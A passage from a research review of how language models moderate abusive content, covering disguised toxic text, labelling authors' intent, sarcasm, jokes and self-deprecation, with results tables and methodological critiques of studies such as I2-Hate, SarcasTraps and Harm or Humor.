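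The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing, either, because the decoding prompt also describes the disguises, asks the model to reason about tone and includes examples. The fairest comparison is with the prompt that has only examples. The decoding prompt caught 10 percentage points more of the toxic comments disguised with split characters, 5 more of those with emoji and 1 more of those with pinyin initials, and it flagged fewer normal comments. These improvements are useful, but they come from one small model and a test in which only toxic text was disguised.

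To test the effect of correct decoding, Wan and colleagues asked five models to predict a review's star rating, first from the coded text and then with the hidden meaning filled in by people. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Model | Coded review | Decoded review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
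| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.89 |

The two small models gained the most. Gemini and DeepSeek gained almost nothing, perhaps because they already understood the codes or could guess the rating from the rest of the review. A model's own restorations contain mistakes, so a decoding step might even have made these two models' predictions worse.

The Chouxiang prompt describes the mechanisms but meets neither of the other two conditions. None of these studies compares a one-digit prompt with and without a silent decoding step, so the value of that step alone is still unknown. KOTOX would suit this comparison because its harmless sentences are disguised too. Researchers could run the same model with no decoding step, with a silent one and with a written one, and count the abusive sentences it misses and the harmless ones it flags.

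## Labelling the speaker's intent as well as the harm

After a model restores the disguised words in a post, it still has to work out why someone wrote them. The Chouxiang prompt has the model do this without recording the answer. Other researchers ask for the intent as a separate label, or have the model write it down before giving a verdict.

### Seven intents and eight impacts

*When Words Wear Masks* (Singhal and Joshi, 2026) presents I2-Hate, a set of 3,296 hateful English posts from X. Its intent labels record why the author wrote a post, and its impact labels record what harm the post could do. A post can have several of each.

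Singhal and Joshi label intent separately from harm because posts that do similar harm may need different responses. They object that most moderation systems only decide whether to remove a post, and that a single scale of hatefulness can't distinguish a malicious threat from a slight made in ignorance.

Three of the intents come from the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished actions driven by emotion, by values and by a calculated goal. The others come from research on threats, trolling and group behaviour. The last column of the table gives the impact that most often accompanies each intent.

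| Intent | What the author is doing | Posts | Most common impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic incitement | Mobilizing or radicalizing people for a goal | 753 | Misinformation (67%) |
| Ideological expression | Stating a hateful belief as a conviction | 717 | Stigmatization (41%) |
| Dominance and subjugation | Humiliating a group to assert power over it | 520 | Psychological harm (74%) |
| Threat and intimidation | Frightening people into silence | 445 | Incitement to violence (83%) |
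| Affective aggression | Lashing out in anger | 441 | Psychological harm (58%) |
| Performative reinforcement | Seeking approval from others who share the hatred | 424 | Normalization of prejudice (78%) |
| Derisive trolling | Provoking people for amusement | 383 | Disruption of public discourse (83%) |

The eight impacts are:

- psychological harm, such as fear or humiliation (853 posts)
- stigmatization and dehumanization (863)
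- normalization of prejudice, which makes it seem acceptable (906)
- glorification of hate, such as praise for an atrocity (444)
- incitement to violence (650)
- incitement to discrimination or exclusion (614)
- disruption of public discourse, which drives people out of a conversation (746)
- misinformation about a group (760)

Some intents and impacts are substantially correlated, although Singhal and Joshi describe the two as largely independent. The strongest correlations are 0.63 between threats and incitement to violence, 0.57 between strategic incitement and misinformation, and 0.52 between trolling and disruption. Six of the seven intents each have an impact that appears in more than half of their posts. The definitions explain part of this overlap, since a call for violence is a sign of both the threat intent and the incitement impact. The impact labels are also predictions from the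 text, because nobody measured how the posts affected their readers.

All seven intents are hostile, so no label fits someone who repeats a stereotype out of ignorance, even though this is one of the cases Singhal and Joshi wanted to distinguish.

### One post, two sets of labels

One of the paper's examples is a post describing a four-panel cartoon. A man who loves his diverse city grows nervous about a group of teenagers, gets carjacked, and consoles himself that at least he isn't racist. The post's author finds the cartoon hilarious "because it's true".

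The annotators labelled the post's intent as both derisive trolling, because it mocks people who would object to it, and performative reinforcement, because it invites like-minded readers to laugh along. They labelled its impact as both stigmatization and normalization of prejudice, because the joke works only if readers accept that the teenagers' background makes them criminals.

A toxicity prompt would reduce all of this to `1`. It would also give a `1` to another of the paper's examples, a post whose author claims to be "just asking questions" about why crime rises when a neighbourhood's population changes. The annotators labelled that post strategic incitement, with misinformation and normalization of prejudice as its impacts. The correct toxicity label for every post in I2-Hate would be `1`, so the label wouldn't show how the posts differ.

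A platform could assign a penalty to each label, though Singhal and Joshi don't. It might stop recommending the cartoon post and warn its author. For the post about crime, it might add a factual correction and check whether other accounts are spreading the same text. It could immediately remove a post with the threat and violence labels, and report it to the police if someone seemed to be in danger.

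### How well people and models agreed

Three annotators labelled every post independently and agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.74 for intent and 0.79 for impact. They had collected the posts themselves after two weeks of training on the categories, so they may have picked posts that fit the categories neatly.

The paper is inconsistent about its annotators. It describes them as computer science undergraduates in one place and as mental health professionals in another, and it gives both 2,408 and 3,296 as the number of posts each of them labelled.

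Singhal and Joshi trained 19 small classifiers on 1,978 of the posts and tested them on 659 others. They also gave four large language models from 2025 the full definitions of all 15 labels. The table shows results for the best classifier on each set of labels and for the language models when given no examples. An exact match means the model chose all the right labels for a post and no others.

| Model | Intent, macro F1 | Intent, exact match | Impact, macro F1 | Impact, exact match |
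|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base (trained) | 0.903 | 81% | 0.805 | 51% |
| BART-large (trained) | 0.877 | 79% | 0.825 | 55% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.639 | 8% | 0.525 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 8% | 0.570 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.608 | 5% | 0.520 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.593 | 5% | 0.548 | 1% |

The language models chose too many labels. In the cartoon example, a model might reasonably add the "misinformation" label because the joke rests on a false generalization, but its answer would then no longer be an exact match. Adding three worked examples to the prompt barely helped, and it lowered the impact scores of three of the four models.

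The language models seem to have labelled only 100 posts, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. The paper reports the share of yes-or-no label decisions that each model got wrong. Seven intents and 100 posts make 700 decisions, and all eight published error shares for intent are whole multiples of 1/700. The error shares for impact are likewise whole multiples of 1/800.

These 100 posts were not typical either. They had at least 1.5 intents per post, compared with 1.12 in the full test set. This minimum comes from the formula used to recover the error counts for Mouse. Llama 4 with three examples made 261 wrong decisions and had an F1 of 0.5348 over all decisions pooled together, so it correctly identified 0.5348 × 261 / (2 × 0.4652), or 150, intents. If the sample had close to 150 intents in total, ChatGPT-5 without examples assigned about 350.

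The classifiers also had the advantage of learning from nearly 2,000 posts how these particular annotators used the labels. Singhal and Joshi conclude that neither larger models nor better prompts can close the gap, but they tested only two versions of the prompt and didn't try asking for just the main intent.

The 19 classifiers scored higher on intent than on impact, with an average macro F1 of 0.882 against 0.788. The annotation guide defines intent as "observable functional intent", and the categories have recognizable phrases, such as mentions of blood boiling in angry posts and a day of reckoning in threats. A classifier can therefore learn to recognize a threat from its wording without knowing what the author wanted.

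### Sorting posts by what the reader has to know

In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) study implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without open insults. They sort posts into three kinds by the information a reader needs to judge them, and their system, FAID, handles each kind differently.

| Kind | What the reader needs | Example | How FAID handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
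| Shallow | Only the words | "He only got the job because he is black." | A small classifier labels it directly |
| Targeted | Knowledge of a hidden target or event | "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in." | A language model explains the references, then a small classifier labels the post and explanation together |
| Context-dependent | The situation | "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities." | A language model guesses the situation, then gives a 1 or 0 |

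Annotators agreed moderately well on the three kinds, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.62 and 0.70 on four datasets, two in English and two in Chinese. Wang, Tao and colleagues tested whether each kind needs its own method by swapping the methods between kinds. The table shows the resulting accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

| Kind of post | Label directly | Explain references first | Guess the situation first |
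|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 78.6% | 69.4% | 80.0% |
| Targeted | 71.1% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Context-dependent | 68.2% | 72.0% | 77.4% |

The extra step helps most on the posts it was designed for. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the step itself, because the direct method uses BERT, a small model from 2018, while the other two also use GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Guessing the situation also gave better results on shallow posts in three of the four datasets. FAID still labels shallow posts directly because that takes a few hundredths of a second, while the language model needs several seconds or more.

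Guessing the situation is also the riskiest method. The language model follows a written playbook, which Wang, Tao and colleagues refine by correcting its mistakes on training posts. Under the initial version, the model should avoid guessing without clues and list competing possibilities when the clues are weak. But it must then treat the guessed context as real when it gives its verdict. A harmless remark could be labelled hate speech because the model wrongly guessed a hostile context.

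FAID's labels depend heavily on its guess about the situation, as one of its errors shows. The dataset labels the sentence about camp facilities as hate, presumably because it alludes to concentration camps. FAID guessed that the situation was harmless and labelled the sentence 0, which counts as an error. That label would have been right if a parent had written the sentence to a child before a summer holiday.

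### Writing down the intent before the verdict

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study memes in *Beyond the Literal*. Models tend to describe what a meme shows and miss what its author meant. If someone posts a smiling cartoon dog with the caption "another great Monday", a model may report a cheerful dog and overlook the complaint about work.

Their prompt asks for a literal description, then the inferred intent, then the answer. For abusive memes, the intent step tells the model to identify coded hate, harmful stereotypes and implicit attacks, and the model then answers "abusive" or "not abusive". The intent step doesn't mention jokes or quotation, so it may steer the model towards finding an attack.

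Zhao and colleagues also train models to use these three steps. They first train the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that match the author's intent and penalize answers that repeat the literal description. The accuracy of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on abusive memes rose from 68.7% to 75.4% after training on the examples, and to 78.1% after reinforcement learning.

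The paper reports what the written steps alone added for two tasks, describing a poster's intent and detecting sarcasm, but not for that verdict. The intent scores in the table measure how closely the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, from 0 to 100.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Describing intent | Detecting sarcasm (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32.8 | 83.7% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 26.7 | 81.2% |
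| Without the written steps | 24.2 | 80.9% |

The last row, where the written steps were removed, shows the largest drop, probably because it lacks reinforcement learning too. Its score of 24.2 is also the score of a version that had neither. If so, the written steps alone added 2.5 points to the intent description score and only 0.3 points to sarcasm accuracy. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which an operator who only writes prompts can't use. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step raised its intent score from 16.0 to 19.1.

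The penalty for literal answers also has to stay moderate. When Zhao and colleagues made it too strong, the model avoided literal readings even when they were right, and it described intent less well, because people often mean roughly what they say.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses a similar order for requests sent to an AI model, with reasoning first, then the intent, then "harmful" or "unharmful". In one of its training set-ups, a teacher model is given the correct label and must write reasoning that supports it without revealing that the label was provided. A model trained on these examples may label more accurately, but the intent it writes could still be a justification for a verdict it has already reached.

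### Making intent a condition

A platform can also ask about intent separately and flag a post only if the answer is yes. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested this on Dynamic, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. Dynamic's definition of hate requires intentional abuse and excludes posts that report or reject hate. The models answered separate questions about intent, target and conduct, and a fixed rule combined the answers.

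Splitting up the question made almost no difference to the strongest models. GPT-6 Sol's macro F1 went from 0.897 to 0.895, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.858 to 0.851. Jev, a cheaper model built to choose from a list of answers, improved from 0.826 to 0.843, but Laya, a smaller model of the same type, fell from 0.655 to 0.534. Laya's recall on hateful posts dropped from 55% to 28%, most often because it labelled the abuse as unintentional.

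Requiring several conditions at once generally carries this risk. If a model answers each of three questions correctly for 90% of hateful posts, and its mistakes are independent, it will find that only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of those posts meet all three conditions. On Dynamic and two datasets whose questions left out intent, splitting the question significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. The models chose their answers without giving reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written analysis of intent would do better.

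### Should moderators judge intent at all?

Platforms' own rules are a strong reason to consider intent. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, point out that Instagram may allow people to share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness of it. If a woman posts a screenshot of the abuse she received, a model that classifies posts by their words alone could delete hers along with the abuser's. Jokes raise the same problem. ToxicBERT, an older classifier, flagged a mock threat to kill someone over dirty dishes.

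An intent taxonomy can prevent these mistakes only if it has separate categories for attacks, jokes and quotation. Mouse has a class for jokes but none for attacks, while I2-Hate has seven classes of attack but none for jokes or quotation. Even a model that applied either taxonomy perfectly could not tell all three apart.

The main objection to labelling intent is that it can't be observed directly. Wang, Koneru and colleagues argue that current methods can't reliably infer it from a short text, and that people struggle to as well. Of the 42 abuse datasets they reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in the annotation process, but only 15 gave annotators any context from which to judge it. They recommend showing annotators and models the surrounding conversation and the author's history. However, this exposes more private information and gives annotators more to disagree about.

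They also suggest asking people why they are sharing something before they post it. Trolls can lie, so the answer would only be evidence of their intent. The question would still help the woman with the screenshot, because Instagram already expects users in her position to make their purpose clear.

The other objection is that harm doesn't require intent. Someone who believes a false rumour about a minority can spread it as effectively as a propagandist. TikTok's definition of hate speech allows for this by covering content that "intends to or does attack" a group. *Beyond Hate* (2026) avoids intent by labelling memes for incivility, which concerns tone, and intolerance, which concerns content. Annotators can judge both without knowing what the meme's author intended.

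One reply is to remove posts based on their likely harm and penalise authors based on their intent. The person who believed the rumour would lose the post but get an explanation instead of a suspension. If the model misjudged intent, the penalty would be wrong, but the rumour would still come down. This works less well for quotation, because an insult that someone repeats to condemn it affects readers differently from the original. A moderator has to understand why the woman posted her screenshot before estimating its harm.

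## Sarcasm and jokes

A post's purpose is especially hard to judge when its author doesn't mean the words literally. On the invented cooking forum, "Lovely recipe, my smoke alarm enjoyed it too" is mild criticism of a dish, which the policy allows. "Lovely recipe, your children must be so brave" is a jab at whoever posted it. Both comments sound friendly if read literally. "I will murder whoever put raisins in this" is literally a death threat, but nobody on the forum would take it seriously.

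A model can miss the jab by reading the praise literally, or by detecting the joke and treating it as an excuse. It can flag the raisin comment by reading the threat literally, or by recognizing the exaggeration but still inferring real hostility. Better sarcasm detection fixes only the literal readings. The other mistakes come from misjudging malice, and the Chouxiang prompt also depends on judging malice because it counts only "extremely malicious sarcasm" as toxic.

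### An early audit of GPT-4's mistakes

In *Watch Your Language* (2023; final version May 2024), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric examined how the first widely used language models made these mistakes. They took 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic by the median judgement of five raters. They gave the models Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and an explanation. With ratings of 5 or more counted as toxic, GPT-4 caught 78% of the toxic comments with a precision of 71%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 32% of the non-toxic ones. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.5, caught 61% of the toxic comments with a precision of 68%.

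Two raters read 100 of GPT-4's misses and 100 of its false positives, chosen at random, and assigned a reason to each error. Among the misses, 27% contained no direct threat or insult, and GPT-4 took 23% for sarcasm or humour and 22% for opinions. The 27% is uncertain, because the paper's table of reasons lists a category called "missing attack" at 45% and none at 27%.

GPT-4 produced 34% of its false positives by reacting to rude words or stereotypes, even in neutral or friendly comments. It also often mistook the person a comment was about for the comment's target. For example, it flagged a sports fan's remark about a "foolish coach" because the coach might find it hurtful, though the coach wasn't in the conversation. In 28% of the false positives, the two raters agreed with GPT-4 rather than the gold label.

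GPT-4 often treated a comment as a joke, rightly or wrongly, and did not flag it. However, the raters relied partly on explanations that GPT-4 gave after rating the comment, so "it was only a joke" may sometimes have been a justification rather than the real reason for the rating.

Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 apply the rules of individual Reddit forums. On r/worldnews, a news forum, they tested it on 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. GPT-3.5 made 244 mistakes. The raters blamed sarcasm for about 34 of the misses (21%) and about six of the false positives (8%).

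Sarcasm caused mostly misses in this sample because moderators had removed half of the comments. Across the forums that Kumar and colleagues later followed live, moderators removed only about 2% of comments. At that rate, the same error rates would produce about one sarcasm-related miss and 13 false positives per 1,000 comments. Six false positives are too few for a precise estimate, but on an ordinary forum, sarcasm could easily cause more harmless comments to be removed than abusive comments to be missed.

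Kumar and colleagues retested GPT-3.5 on the posts it had misclassified, this time showing it the comment each post replied to. This corrected 40% of its false positives and 6% of the toxic posts it had missed. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of context because the retest covered only the mistakes, as in Fillies and Paschke's algospeak test.

### YouTube and TikTok comments

In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) used a one-digit prompt on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Most were in English, with a few in Arabic and Indonesian. Two reviewers labelled 26% of the comments harmful, meaning bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults or death-related threats. The prompt didn't include this definition and only told the model to understand "the context, tone and potential impact" of the comment and answer 0 or 1. The software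 allowed at most ten tokens for the answer.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 84% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 87% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 72% | 2% |

Muminovic describes models missing sarcastic insults and wrongly flagging harmless remarks. Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham", which calls a video's creator insane by referring to the asylum in the Batman comics. It also wrongly flagged some sarcastic remarks and casual roasts. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", an ordinary exaggeration under a music video, but missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", which Muminovic lists among jokes with disguised hostility. That comment is cruel even when read literally, so sarcasm can hardly be the whole explanation. Muminovic reviewed 200 disagreements by hand but doesn't report how many involved sarcasm.

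Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, tested how context affects toxicity labels for 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, 51% of them toxic. In a prompt that asked for a one-digit label, they listed "harmful sarcasm" as a form of toxicity and told the model to consider slang, tone and culture. A second version of the prompt added a short description of the video. The table shows the results without and with that description.

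| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% → 80% | 65% → 79% | 15% → 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% → 94% | 58% → 69% | 4% → 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% → 86% | 60% → 79% | 9% → 14% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% → 90% | 52% → 63% | 4% → 7% |

Every model flagged the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" only when given the video's description, which showed that the comment was about a politician who had struggled through an interview. But descriptions also led to mistakes. Under a football video, someone joked that a player who had stopped a counter-attack with a foul "should have received veteran status". GPT-3.5 and Gemini wrongly flagged the joke when given the description, perhaps because they connected a match involving Serbia with the wars of the 1990s.

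Whether the extra context is worthwhile depends on the model and on how much abuse a site has. If the error rates changed by the same amounts on the invented forum of 80 toxic and 920 harmless posts, GPT-4.1 would catch about 9 more toxic posts and wrongly flag about 8 more harmless ones. Gemini would catch about 15 more and wrongly flag about 43 more.

The descriptions may also have been unusually good. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic knew the videos, labelled the comments themselves, and then wrote the descriptions by hand. The descriptions therefore gave the models much of the knowledge behind the gold labels, which an automatic summary might leave out. But they still had gaps. For example, the description of a video in which a TikTok star threw money in the street didn't mention his hairstyle, which many commenters were mocking.

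Models can also judge the same joke differently depending on who tells it to whom. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) gave five models 400 jokes that mention no social group, and changed only the identities of the speaker and listener. The models judged the speaker's intent to be malicious (scored as 1), uncertain (0) or benign (−1). When an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person, GPT-4o's average score was 0.41 higher than when the roles were reversed, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 0.77 higher. The jokes had nothing to do with disability; if they had, a moderator might have had good reason to consider who was telling them.

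### Separating sarcasm from hate

None of these comment studies labelled sarcasm separately, so they can't show how much it adds to a model's error rates. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) does label it separately, in 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site. Three native speakers labelled each entry once for hate speech and once for sarcasm, so the entries fall into four groups.

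One user answered the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?" by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do, which is sarcastic but harmless. Another wrote, under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, that people who had fled a war surely deserved a little time by the sea. The annotators judged this mock sympathy both sarcastic and hateful.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B received a zero-shot prompt with a definition of hate speech and had to return a label with a short justification. The published precision and recall are enough to recover the number of mistakes in each group:

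| Model | Hateful entries missed: not sarcastic | Hateful entries missed: sarcastic | Harmless entries flagged: not sarcastic | Harmless entries flagged: sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 of 154 (1%) | 17 of 94 (18%) | 32 of 124 (26%) | 59 of 107 (55%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 154 (2%) | 23 of 94 (24%) | 52 of 124 (42%) | 64 of 107 (60%) |

False positives and false negatives were both more common in sarcastic entries, and GPT-4.1's false positive rate doubled. Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that the models often mistook sarcastic political criticism for hate speech. Small classifiers trained on Turkish hate speech mainly made the opposite mistake, catching only 29–40% of sarcastic hateful entries, compared with 66–82% of non-sarcastic ones.

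These rates are probably higher than on a typical forum, because Metin and Keküllüoğlu picked discussions about Greeks, Jews and refugees where hostility was likely. A harmless joke in such a discussion is unusually hard to label. But their choice makes the comparison between the groups fairer, since the harmless and hateful entries deal with the same subjects.

### Overt and covert harm in jokes

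*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, March 2026) tested models only on jokes. Its collection has 3,000 written jokes, two thirds in English and one third in Arabic, along with about 6,000 memes and 1,200 videos. Seven annotators labelled every item as safe or harmful, and each harmful one as explicit or implicit. Explicit jokes are openly offensive, while implicit ones need some working out, such as the joke that a man's wife is like treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel.

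The table shows the share of harmful written jokes that six models caught. The share of safe jokes they wrongly flagged can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | English: implicit caught | English: explicit caught | English: safe flagged | Arabic: implicit caught | Arabic: explicit caught | Arabic: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 90% | 8% | 72% | 86% | 12% |
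| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 5% | 47% | 66% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 57% | 1% | 48% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 69% | 4% | 62% | 78% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 96% | 19% | 55% | 77% | 19% |
| ALLaM-7B | 88% | 99% | 44% | 92% | 98% | 76% |

In Arabic, the four GPT and Gemini models caught 14 to 22 percentage points fewer implicit jokes than explicit ones. In English, the gap was under three points for the two GPT models, and both Gemini models did better on the implicit jokes. So covert harm isn't always harder to catch in English text, but it was much harder to catch in English memes, where GPT-5.2 caught 88% of the explicit ones and 50% of the implicit ones.

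ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, caught almost all the harmful Arabic jokes, but only because it also flagged three quarters of the safe ones. Sharshar and colleagues emphasize recall, the share of harmful jokes a model catches, because they consider missing a harmful joke the worse mistake. A platform that chose a model on recall alone would pick ALLaM.

The results also depend on an unusually broad definition of harm. The annotation guideline calls a joke harmful if it contains sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes "capable of causing discomfort". One joke labelled harmful is a mild pun on the "ups and downs" of having a penis. GPT-5.2 noticed the innuendo but answered that the joke demeaned nobody. This counts as a miss, although many moderators would agree with the model.

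This guideline also makes the safe jokes easy to classify. Most dark but good-natured jokes count as harmful, so a model could do well by reacting to the subject without understanding the joke. The low false positive rates therefore can't be compared with those from SarcasTraps, where the harmless entries were about the same groups as the hateful ones. GPT-5.2 still occasionally flagged a harmless joke because of its subject. For example, it labeled "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes" as body shaming.

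The prompt for written jokes requires a verdict before the reasoning. This order probably mattered little for GPT-5.2, because Sharshar and colleagues set its reasoning effort to high, and it reasons in a separate phase before writing its answer. GPT-4o had no such phase, so its verdict came before any reasoning. GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-4o could come from being a newer model, from reasoning first, or from both.

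### Which kinds of sarcasm models confuse

Recognizing sarcasm and judging toxicity are separate tasks. A model could label every sarcastic comment correctly without identifying which ones to remove, since the minibus answer and the mock sympathy for refugees would get the same label. Identifying the type of sarcasm would help more, because mocking yourself differs from mocking someone else.

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) divides sarcasm into seven types and labels 690 lines of television dialogue. Five models chose a type for each line or answered that it wasn't sarcastic. The table compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet under two prompts with a fifth human annotator, whose answers the researchers checked against the majority answer of the first four. One prompt had Claude reason step by step, and the other had it compare the emotion of the situation with the emotion of the words.

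| Type | What the speaker does | Step-by-step prompt | Emotion prompt | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | Mocks themselves | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Brooding | Hides frustration behind politeness | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Deadpan | Uses a flat, emotionless tone | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | Pays an insincere compliment | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Obnoxious | Mocks someone else rudely | 25% | 39% | 67% |
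| Raging | Exaggerates in anger | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Manic | Sounds wildly overenthusiastic | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Not sarcastic | Means what they say | 91% | 66% | 95% |

Claude and the human annotator differ most on self-deprecation. Gao and colleagues tried four prompts on each of the five models. The most common wrong label for self-deprecating sarcasm was "deadpan" in 11 of the 20 combinations and "not sarcastic" in the other 9.

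Calling self-deprecating sarcasm "deadpan" is partly right, because self-deprecation describes the target and deadpan describes the tone. "Oh yeah, I'm a genius — I only failed twice!" mocks the speaker, and anyone could say it in a flat voice. But the task allows only one answer, and the models saw only text, which doesn't show tone of voice. The label "deadpan" also omits the fact most useful to a moderator, that the speaker is the target. The models often gave the same label to obnoxious sarcasm, which mocks other people, so a moderation system couldn't safely treat "deadpan" as harmless.

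A model that labels self-deprecation "not sarcastic" has taken the words literally. This would be harmless with the "genius" line, which would be read as a boast, but it could do harm when someone jokingly calls themselves a worthless idiot, because the literal reading is an insult.

The models also misclassified some playful insults as hostile. In one scene, a man teases his friend about "Liars' Lane" and calls him "you big liar". The annotators labelled the line not sarcastic, but every model labelled it obnoxious sarcasm. The models had the preceding dialogue, so a lack of context doesn't explain this error.

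Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's overall accuracy from 51% to 57% but lowered its macro F1 from 0.30 to 0.25. The step-by-step prompt included an instruction to assume speakers were sincere unless there was strong evidence otherwise. Claude therefore did well on sincere lines but missed more of the sarcasm. The change in accuracy may be due more to that instruction than to the reasoning.

Recent models seem much better at recognizing sarcasm when it is clear. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models sort 1,000 invented posts about academic research into five categories, one of them sarcasm. The best cheap models agreed with the reference labels on 97–99% of the posts. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, agreed on 4% of the hardest sarcastic ones. But Haman kept a post only if three leading models had all given it the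 same label, which removed most of the ambiguous posts. The posts are also far from abusive. In *Small Wins Big*, a test on mixed Hindi and English, language models often misjudged whether a sentence was sarcastic when it contained offensive words or mentioned politics, and posts that need moderation often do both. (*Small Wins Big* (2026) also found that a small trained classifier failed for a different reason, mostly on sentences with too little context.)

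### What has improved since 2023

GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.75 in Kumar and colleagues' audit, and GPT-4.1 had 0.86 on Muminovic's YouTube comments. The two tests have little in common, so the difference is weak evidence of two years of progress. Half of the comments in the first test were toxic, compared with 26% in the second. Correcting for this would widen the gap, because GPT-4's precision would drop to about 47% if only 26% of the comments were toxic.

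The labels could explain much of the remaining difference. Kumar and colleagues used the median of five raters, on a dataset where people disagreed a great deal. Muminovic's two reviewers agreed on 91% of the comments and settled the rest by discussion. Comments that people find easy to judge are probably easier for models too. GPT-4.1's results also depended heavily on the test. Its recall was 84% on the YouTube comments and 58% on the Balkan ones when it was given no context. The Balkan study counted sarcastic jabs and demeaning jokes as toxic, while the YouTube study counted only fairly serious abuse. The languages also differed.

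Comparing models on the same texts is more reliable. Subtracting the false positive rate from the recall gives a rough score that doesn't rise just because a model flags more texts. The score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Texts | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Balkan comments, no context | 0.50 (GPT-3.5) | 0.54 (GPT-4.1) |
| Balkan comments, with context | 0.58 (GPT-3.5) | 0.64 (GPT-4.1) |
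| English jokes | 0.74 (GPT-4o) | 0.81 (GPT-5.2) |
| Arabic jokes | 0.52 (GPT-4o) | 0.66 (GPT-5.2) |

The newer model was better overall each time, with the largest gain on Arabic jokes. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged far fewer harmless comments than GPT-3.5 but missed more toxic ones. GPT-5.2 caught more harmful jokes than GPT-4o but also wrongly flagged more safe ones. Operators therefore can't assume that upgrading will reduce both kinds of mistake.

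None of these pairs isolates sarcasm. Among the tests here, only SarcasTraps does, and it used GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, both well behind the models available when it appeared in October 2026. Running a current model on its four groups would show whether better recognition of sarcasm has led to better verdicts. Researchers could also make a direct comparison with 2023 by rerunning all 10,000 comments in Kumar and colleagues' study. Rerunning only GPT-4's 200 mistakes would not be enough, because a new model could correct those and make just as many on other comments.

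## Self-deprecation and reclaimed slurs

Unlike sarcasm, self-deprecating comments and reclaimed slurs can be meant literally, but a moderator still can't judge them by their words alone. The same words may or may not be an attack, depending on who writes them and about whom. On the invented cooking forum, "What an idiot, who puts a salad in the oven?" is an insult if it replies to someone else's post and a joke if the writer has just ruined their own dinner.

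Self-insults and reclaimed slurs raise this problem in different ways. Anyone can call themselves an idiot, and the word keeps its negative meaning, but the author is the only target. A reclaimed slur expresses pride or closeness, but usually only when a member of the targeted group uses it. A gay man might use one for himself, a friend or a whole crowd, while a stranger who copies his post word for word could be attacking all of them.

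A model can often detect a self-insult from an "I" or "me" in the text, but detecting a reclaimed slur may require information about the author that the text doesn't contain. The two overlap when people apply a slur, or a word often used as an insult, to themselves. One person interviewed for *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech software, had seen an algorithm misjudge remarks like "I'm so gay".

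### Few direct tests of self-insults

Few studies directly test how models moderate self-insults. The Chouxiang prompt specifies that self-deprecation isn't toxic, and Sarc7 measured how often models recognize self-deprecating sarcasm, but neither study counted how often models flag harmless self-insults.

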